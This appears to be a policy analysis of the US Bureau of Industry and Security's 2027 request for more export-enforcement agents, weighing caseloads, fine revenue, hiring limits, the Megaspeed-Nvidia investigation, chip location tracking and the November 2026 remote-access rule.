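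Even if the true gap is half as large as it appears, BIS agents have more cases than their counterparts, and with 19 leads per agent, some promising evidence probably gets no attention. But the comparison doesn't show how many agents Congress should fund.

BIS claimed that 193 more agents would cut the average caseload to "approximately 6 to 10" cases per agent. With about 150 investigators and 23 cases each, it had roughly 3,450 cases. Dividing those among 343 agents would give each about 10, the top of that range, or more than 11 if the average was 26 rather than 23. Adding the 290 agents in the newer request to the original 150 would bring the average to about 8. Both estimates hold only if the new agents open no cases of their own, but opening cases is much of the reason to hire them.

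### Does enforcement pay for itself?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told House appropriators in April 2026 that new agents would bring in more money than they cost. He said the agents stop companies from breaking the rules, and then the fines "make way, way more revenue for the United States of America". Two months earlier, Peters had reported that Export Enforcement cost $87 million in fiscal year 2025 and brought in $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties, more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution. The total of about $278 million is 3.2 times the cost.

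In fiscal year 2024, by contrast, BIS reported over $6.5 million in civil penalties, nearly $5 million in criminal fines, nearly $3 million in forfeitures and over $15 million in restitution. The total was about $30 million, against enforcement funding of $86 million. Over the two years, these amounts came to about 1.8 times enforcement funding, with nearly all of the money coming in fiscal year 2025.

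Kessler told Congress that penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. His figures can't be added to the ones above because he counted only penalties and appears to have used calendar years.

A few large settlements explain much of the swing. In July 2025, near the end of the fiscal year, BIS fined Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip design software, $95 million for exports to companies on the Entity List. This was the year's largest publicised fine, and it made up half of the year's penalties and about a third of the $278 million total. Without it, the total would still have been about twice the cost of enforcement. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay $252 million, the maximum the law allowed in its case. That settlement falls in fiscal year 2026 and is twice that year's enforcement budget.

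BIS has also claimed that its special agents have each generated an average of more than $3.3 million a year in penalties since 2012. With 150 agents, that would be about $500 million a year, far more than the penalties of fiscal years 2024 and 2025 combined. The average includes exceptional penalties, such as $1.19 billion against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2017 and $300 million against the disk-drive maker Seagate in 2023. If Congress relied on fines to cover salaries, it would therefore depend on occasional very large cases.

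BIS can't spend the fines. Federal agencies normally have to pay them into the Treasury, and under the appropriation text in its 2025 request, BIS could keep only payments for materials and services. Criminal fines generally go to the Crime Victims Fund. In *Senate Report 119-44*, the Senate Appropriations Committee asked Justice Department lawyers to keep that fund in mind as a place to deposit penalties. Restitution goes to victims, so it isn't government revenue. Lutnick's claim is about the government as a whole, but even on that basis Peters left out some costs, such as the prosecutors and FBI agents who work on the same cases.

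The value of the 2027 request depends on how much the additional agents would bring in, which the average return does not show. If BIS brought in as much each year as it did in fiscal year 2025, the proposed $301 million enforcement unit would run at a small loss. To do better, the new agents would have to find more large cases, not just finish existing ones sooner. Kessler reported in July 2026 that administrative penalties for the year were already double those of 2025, but the Applied Materials penalty probably accounts for most of that total.

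These fines are also poor evidence about AI chip smuggling. Cadence and Applied Materials are established American companies with the money to pay and a strong interest in settling. Their violations helped Chinese companies design and manufacture chips, but neither case involved smuggling Nvidia processors through a shell company. Edwards (2026), in *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape*, notes that BIS has also penalised companies over record-keeping and over calculations of the American content in their foreign-made goods.

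Smuggling cases usually end differently. The Texas and Florida cases that Peters cited led to arrests and indictments. A front company may have no assets by the time agents reach it, and the organisers may be abroad. Agents can seize chips and money if they arrive early enough, but the main benefit of stopping a shipment is keeping the chips out of China, and that brings in no revenue. If Congress judged BIS by its income, managers would have a reason to move agents from smuggling cases to cases against large companies.

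The fines may still deter some smuggling indirectly. A server maker that has seen another company pay $252 million has more reason to question a large order from an unknown buyer in Malaysia. This may be the best argument for counting the corporate cases, but nobody has measured the effect.

### Could the Bureau use the money?

Before 2025, BIS had little trouble spending what it received. In fiscal year 2024, Export Enforcement had 247 positions and staff time equal to 240 full-time employees, so few of its positions can have been vacant for long. BIS as a whole ended the year with only about $2 million unspent. But it was then replacing people who left, not trying to double in size.

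Staff turnover at the Bureau has since been close to 20 per cent. If enforcement staff left at that rate for a year, BIS would have to replace about 60 of the 299 just to stay the same size. To reach 669 in that year, it would need at least 430 recruits. Senior officials have left as well, and by January 2026 *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) was describing upheaval at the Bureau. These losses matter more in a year of rapid growth because experienced people have to train the recruits and check their work. The auditors who examined the Bureau's end-use checks had already found weak supervision with the smaller staff.

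New special agents also take time to become useful, because they need a background investigation and about three months of basic federal training, and then have to learn export control law. If Congress passed the 2027 budget next March, most of the new agents would probably not handle their own cases before 2028. At the present pace, many of those cases would close in 2032 or later. Officers abroad and analysts could produce results sooner, since a check takes days or weeks.

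BIS expected to hire faster. In its 2026 request, it sought 226 enforcement positions and budgeted for 176 years of full-time work from them in the first year. That meant filling the posts, on average, within about three months of 1 October 2025, but Congress did not pass the budget until January 2026.

Neither Peters nor Kessler told Congress how many of the 52 additional positions BIS had filled. Appropriators could ask for that number before they settle the 2027 budget, because it would be the best available guide to whether the Bureau could fill 370 more. GAO recommended in 2025 that the Commerce Department carry out long-term workforce planning for BIS, and the department agreed. A plan with yearly hiring targets would make the request much easier to judge. Uncertainty about hiring is a good reason to phase in the money or let BIS carry it over, but a weak one for refusing it, because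 BIS can't start recruiting for unfunded posts.

### More agents, less guidance

Sheppard Mullin's "More Guards, No Guides," published on Mondaq, objected that the 2027 increase would go almost entirely to enforcement rather than to help with licensing. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reported that penalties are rising while government training and outreach to exporters have slowed. Two months later, Powers's *Mind the Gap* (2026) made a similar point about the Commerce Department and proposed steps to keep the burden of compliance manageable.

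This could weaken enforcement as well as inconvenience companies. A sales manager who receives a smuggler's order may need guidance on which warning signs BIS takes seriously. Large server makers can hire lawyers to advise them, but a small distributor may simply guess. A manager who recognizes the signs can refuse the order, or report it so that BIS learns about the buyer before the servers leave. The Bureau acknowledged in its 2026 request that enforcement depends especially on help from American industry and universities.

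The administration has not answered the objection directly. Kessler argued that under the previous administration BIS rubber-stamped licences and too many companies treated penalties as a cost of doing business, so BIS needed heavier enforcement to change their behaviour. Peters said more bluntly that companies should "follow the law or be prepared for the consequences." That is a reasonable reply to companies that ignore clear rules, but it does not help those that cannot tell what the rules require. Peters also promised that more staff would mean more outreach to business, but he gave no figures.

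The request does include 38 more engineers and technical experts for Export Administration. Kessler said they would support enforcement, so exporters would get little of their time. Even for enforcement the number looks low, at one for every seven or eight new agents, compared with one for every four or five agents at BIS in 2025. Unless the engineers work faster, agents could wait longer to find out whether a shipment needed a licence.

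## The Megaspeed investigation and the doubt that staffing is the main problem

The case for hiring more agents depends on the Bureau's leaders letting them follow a good lead to its end. In November 2026, the Megaspeed investigation gave members of both parties and the Treasury Secretary reason to doubt that they would. Megaspeed is a data centre company in Singapore that spent billions of dollars on Nvidia chips. In a letter to Lutnick (Senator Cotton's office, 2025), the Republican senator Tom Cotton described it as a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company that he said the Chinese government owned.

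### Two accounts of one investigation

The Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) published a chronology of the investigation in a joint statement dated 16 November. BIS noticed suspicious activity while monitoring chip sales and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

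A week earlier the New York Times had published a less flattering account of the handover, based on unnamed officials. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the agents about the case, saying that Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to do so. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep handling the case strictly according to the rules, according to a summary by Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*. Agents often talk to companies about cases that involve them, but these agents were alarmed because Nvidia had invoked their superior's name, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). Some officials thought Kessler's contact with Nvidia broke procedure and could taint the case. The Justice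 Department asked Commerce to pause, and the agents stopped work late in 2025.

The Commerce Department maintains that it followed proper procedure. The joint statement does not mention the email or give a date or reason for the transfer. The New York Times still described the Commerce inquiry as "active" in October 2025, in an article reposted as World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. That fits better with a halt late in the year than with an ordinary move to prosecutors after the June check, which a reader would assume because the statement puts the transfer straight after the check. The departments said they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting but did not identify any error.

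The email drew more attention because Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has acknowledged a relationship with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China calls the accusation groundless. No published evidence links the relationship to the email or to the transfer.

No one has publicly proved that Megaspeed sent chips to China. Prosecutors had announced no charges by 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) described Singapore's own investigation as still open in late November. Singapore's government says it asked the United States for help in September 2025 and received little.

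On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out.

### A shortage or a decision?

BIS found Megaspeed through its own monitoring. It had about 150 agents and only one post in South-East Asia, but it then got Singapore's cooperation, inspected the company and questioned its chief executive. If the New York Times is right about the halt, a decision stopped the agents' work, and another hundred agents would not have changed that.

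The decision may have been sound. Prosecutors normally lead criminal cases, and removing BIS from a case that the bureau's head might have compromised could have protected the evidence. The Justice Department can also use the FBI, so the investigation could have continued after BIS stopped working on it.

The delay in listing Megaspeed is harder to defend. BIS waited 17 months after the June 2025 check, although it can list a company because of a risk, without proving a crime. Officials sometimes postpone a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but there was little secrecy left to protect because agents had already interviewed the chief executive, Nvidia had stopped selling to the company, and the New York Times had described the inquiry by October 2025. A listing would also have bound other suppliers, which Nvidia's "no sell" list does not.

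Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that Commerce had not acted, and when a reporter asked Trump about Lutnick's role, he answered, "He might have delayed it." The Megaspeed group were the first additions to the Entity List since October 2025. The administration had held off listing more than 100 other companies flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek and the memory chipmaker CXMT, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Few of the 100 are likely to be chip smugglers, but officials had already done enough work to flag them, and more analysts would only have added to the number of companies awaiting a decision.

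This is good evidence that leaders' decisions can waste the capacity BIS has, but much weaker evidence that BIS has enough capacity. The agents opened the case in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for records until May 2025, at least four months later and possibly more than a year. They may have needed that time to gather evidence quietly, or been busy with other cases.

Megaspeed is also an unusual case, because it was one of Nvidia's large customers and became famous through a scandal. A shell company in Malaysia with 400 servers would probably never come to an under secretary's attention, so its file is more likely to sit unread than to be taken away. Because BIS did pursue Megaspeed, the case can't show how many leads go uninvestigated.

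### Seventeen defendants

The two departments defended their record in the joint statement, writing that prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. The 17 presumably include the three people in the Super Micro case.

The count shows that the present staff can help build large cases, but not what they miss. Six investigations would be a good result if eight smuggling networks were operating and a poor one if there were sixty, and nobody knows how many there are. The number of cases can also rise because smuggling has grown, even while agents catch a smaller share of it. The government also may not prove these charges.

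Even the size of a charged scheme depends on what one counts. BIS values the Super Micro case at $2.5 billion, while senators on the Senate Banking Committee put it at about $510 million in a March 2026 letter, a figure that probably covers only part of the scheme. The senators wrote that the alleged diversion "was not a gap in the rules" but a deliberate effort to evade them. That supports the case for more investigators over new regulations, at least for this scheme.

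The departments also claimed an eighteen-fold increase in penalties over the Biden administration. They were probably comparing with 2024 alone. They cannot have meant all four Biden years, because eighteen times the Seagate fine alone would be $5.4 billion, far more than BIS has reported in penalties since.

### Fines and informants

If BIS can't watch every seller, Congress could raise the fines for those BIS catches. The maximum administrative fine is now twice the value of the deal or about $374,000, whichever is greater. Peters told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that this was too little to deter violators, comparing it with the maximum fine for arms export violations, about $1.2 million per transaction.

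That comparison is misleading for AI chips because the flat sum matters only for deals worth less than $187,000, and a single AI server can cost more than that. Even the arms limit would not raise the maximum penalty for orders above $600,000. To raise it for those orders, Congress would have to increase the multiple.

Suppose a distributor expects to earn $5 million on a $50 million order. BIS can fine it at most $100 million, twice the order's value, so a distributor that cares only about money will refuse the order if it sees more than a 5 per cent chance of paying the full fine. If Congress raised the limit to four times the order's value, a 2.5 per cent chance would be enough. In theory, doubling the fine deters as much as doubling the detection rate, and it requires no new agents. The present limit does restrict fines in practice, since Applied Materials paid the maximum.

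The main objection is that higher limits would do little to deter front companies without assets, so they would mainly affect manufacturers and distributors. Peters said the administration would work with Congress on the right level but proposed no figure.

Offering whistleblowers a share of the penalty might persuade people inside the front companies to talk. A warehouse manager who repacks servers for China knows things that an analyst cannot learn from shipping records. The Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in large cases. In April 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would create a similar programme at BIS.

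If a reward scheme is funded from fines, a tip about a shell company with no money may earn nothing, even if it stops many chips from being smuggled. Rewards would also attract false and trivial tips, which agents would have to separate from the good ones. The scheme would make each investigator more productive, but BIS would still need staff to handle the tips.

### Chips that report where they are

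Congress is closer to acting on location checks. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach three such bills, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). They appear to include the Chip Security Act, which addresses smuggling directly. Congress still has to publish and pass the final text, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

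The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion of advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose an inspection, a company's own declaration or a signal from the chip.

In a typical design for the signal, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a message needs at least 17 milliseconds to get there and back. If a chip answers a Singaporean server in 10 milliseconds, it isn't in Shenzhen. A slow reply is less informative because congestion could also cause it. If a chip stops answering, someone has to find out whether it was smuggled,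 unplugged or moved to a closed network.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking chips was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account, and he has nothing from the company in writing.

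Each verification method also has gaps. The committee's text allows "periodic" inspections as one option. Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a company could move incriminating hardware before a scheduled visit. BIS already has this problem with its own end-use checks. If the department chose declarations, a smuggler could lie. Location signals would be far better than either at exposing chips that have left the country, but they would not reveal whether a Chinese customer was renting a chip over the internet.

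### What sellers can check, and Nvidia's position

Nvidia and the companies that build its servers see orders, delivery addresses and requests for technical support long before BIS does. Stricter rules would require them to ask who owns a buyer, whether it has a building with enough power for the chips, and who will use the chips. Bessent has publicly asked whether Nvidia knew its client. Until recently, BIS mostly recommended such checks without requiring them.

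Sellers have a reason not to look hard for smuggling, since they lose the sale if they find it. In 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang told reporters there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of the company's systems weighs nearly two tons, in remarks quoted by Senator Banks's office (2026). A system that heavy is hard to carry by hand, but smugglers can still ship it in a container.

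Huang's position has since changed. In a written statement to two House committees on 1 December 2026, he wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. In his statement for a Senate hearing two days later, he wrote only that he "did not believe" it was doing so. *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026) compares the two statements and reports the change. The Senate wording would remain true even if investigators proved diversion. Huang still says he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them.

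Huang also conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Nvidia has set up a board committee on export controls, created two executive posts for compliance and expanded its use of Fleet Intelligence, a tool it introduced in 2025 to combat smuggling. These steps may help, but they all came after the Megaspeed case, in which Nvidia stopped selling the month after BIS asked for its records. It may have had other reasons, but the timing suggests that the request prompted it to stop when its own checks had not. Duties on sellers therefore probably work best when sellers expect someone to follow up.

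### The rule of November 2026

On the day of the joint statement, BIS also released a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that makes some of these checks compulsory. It took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports.

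Under the licence requirement, investigators no longer have to show that servers sold to a shell company, such as a young Malaysian firm, were meant for China. Shipping the servers to that company without a licence is a violation wherever they end up. BIS can also order a pre-licence check before any servers leave.

BIS could have had such a tool earlier. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. But in May 2025, the month its agents asked Nvidia for the Megaspeed records, BIS announced it would not enforce the rule. Industry and allied governments had complained about the worldwide system, but BIS did not require licences for even these five countries until 18 months later. That delay supports those who blame the rules more than the number of agents.

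BIS also addressed customers who rent chips remotely. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. A hall of 400 servers with eight chips each would have more than four times as many. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

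Exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must now investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. Companies that hold the contracts and billing records will therefore do part of the investigating. This will cost them money, and Morrison Foerster expects disputes over how to add up computing power at linked sites and over BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

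The Bureau's own work will also grow. Licensing officers will have to judge sales to five more countries, and analysts will have to read the exporters' reports. Some smugglers will probably respond by creating an American parent company or moving to a country that is not on the list. A Chinese customer might also spread its rentals over several unconnected data centres, each just below the limit. To detect that, officers visiting a data centre will need to examine customer accounts and network links as well as serial numbers, which takes longer and requires skills that few export inspectors have needed until now.
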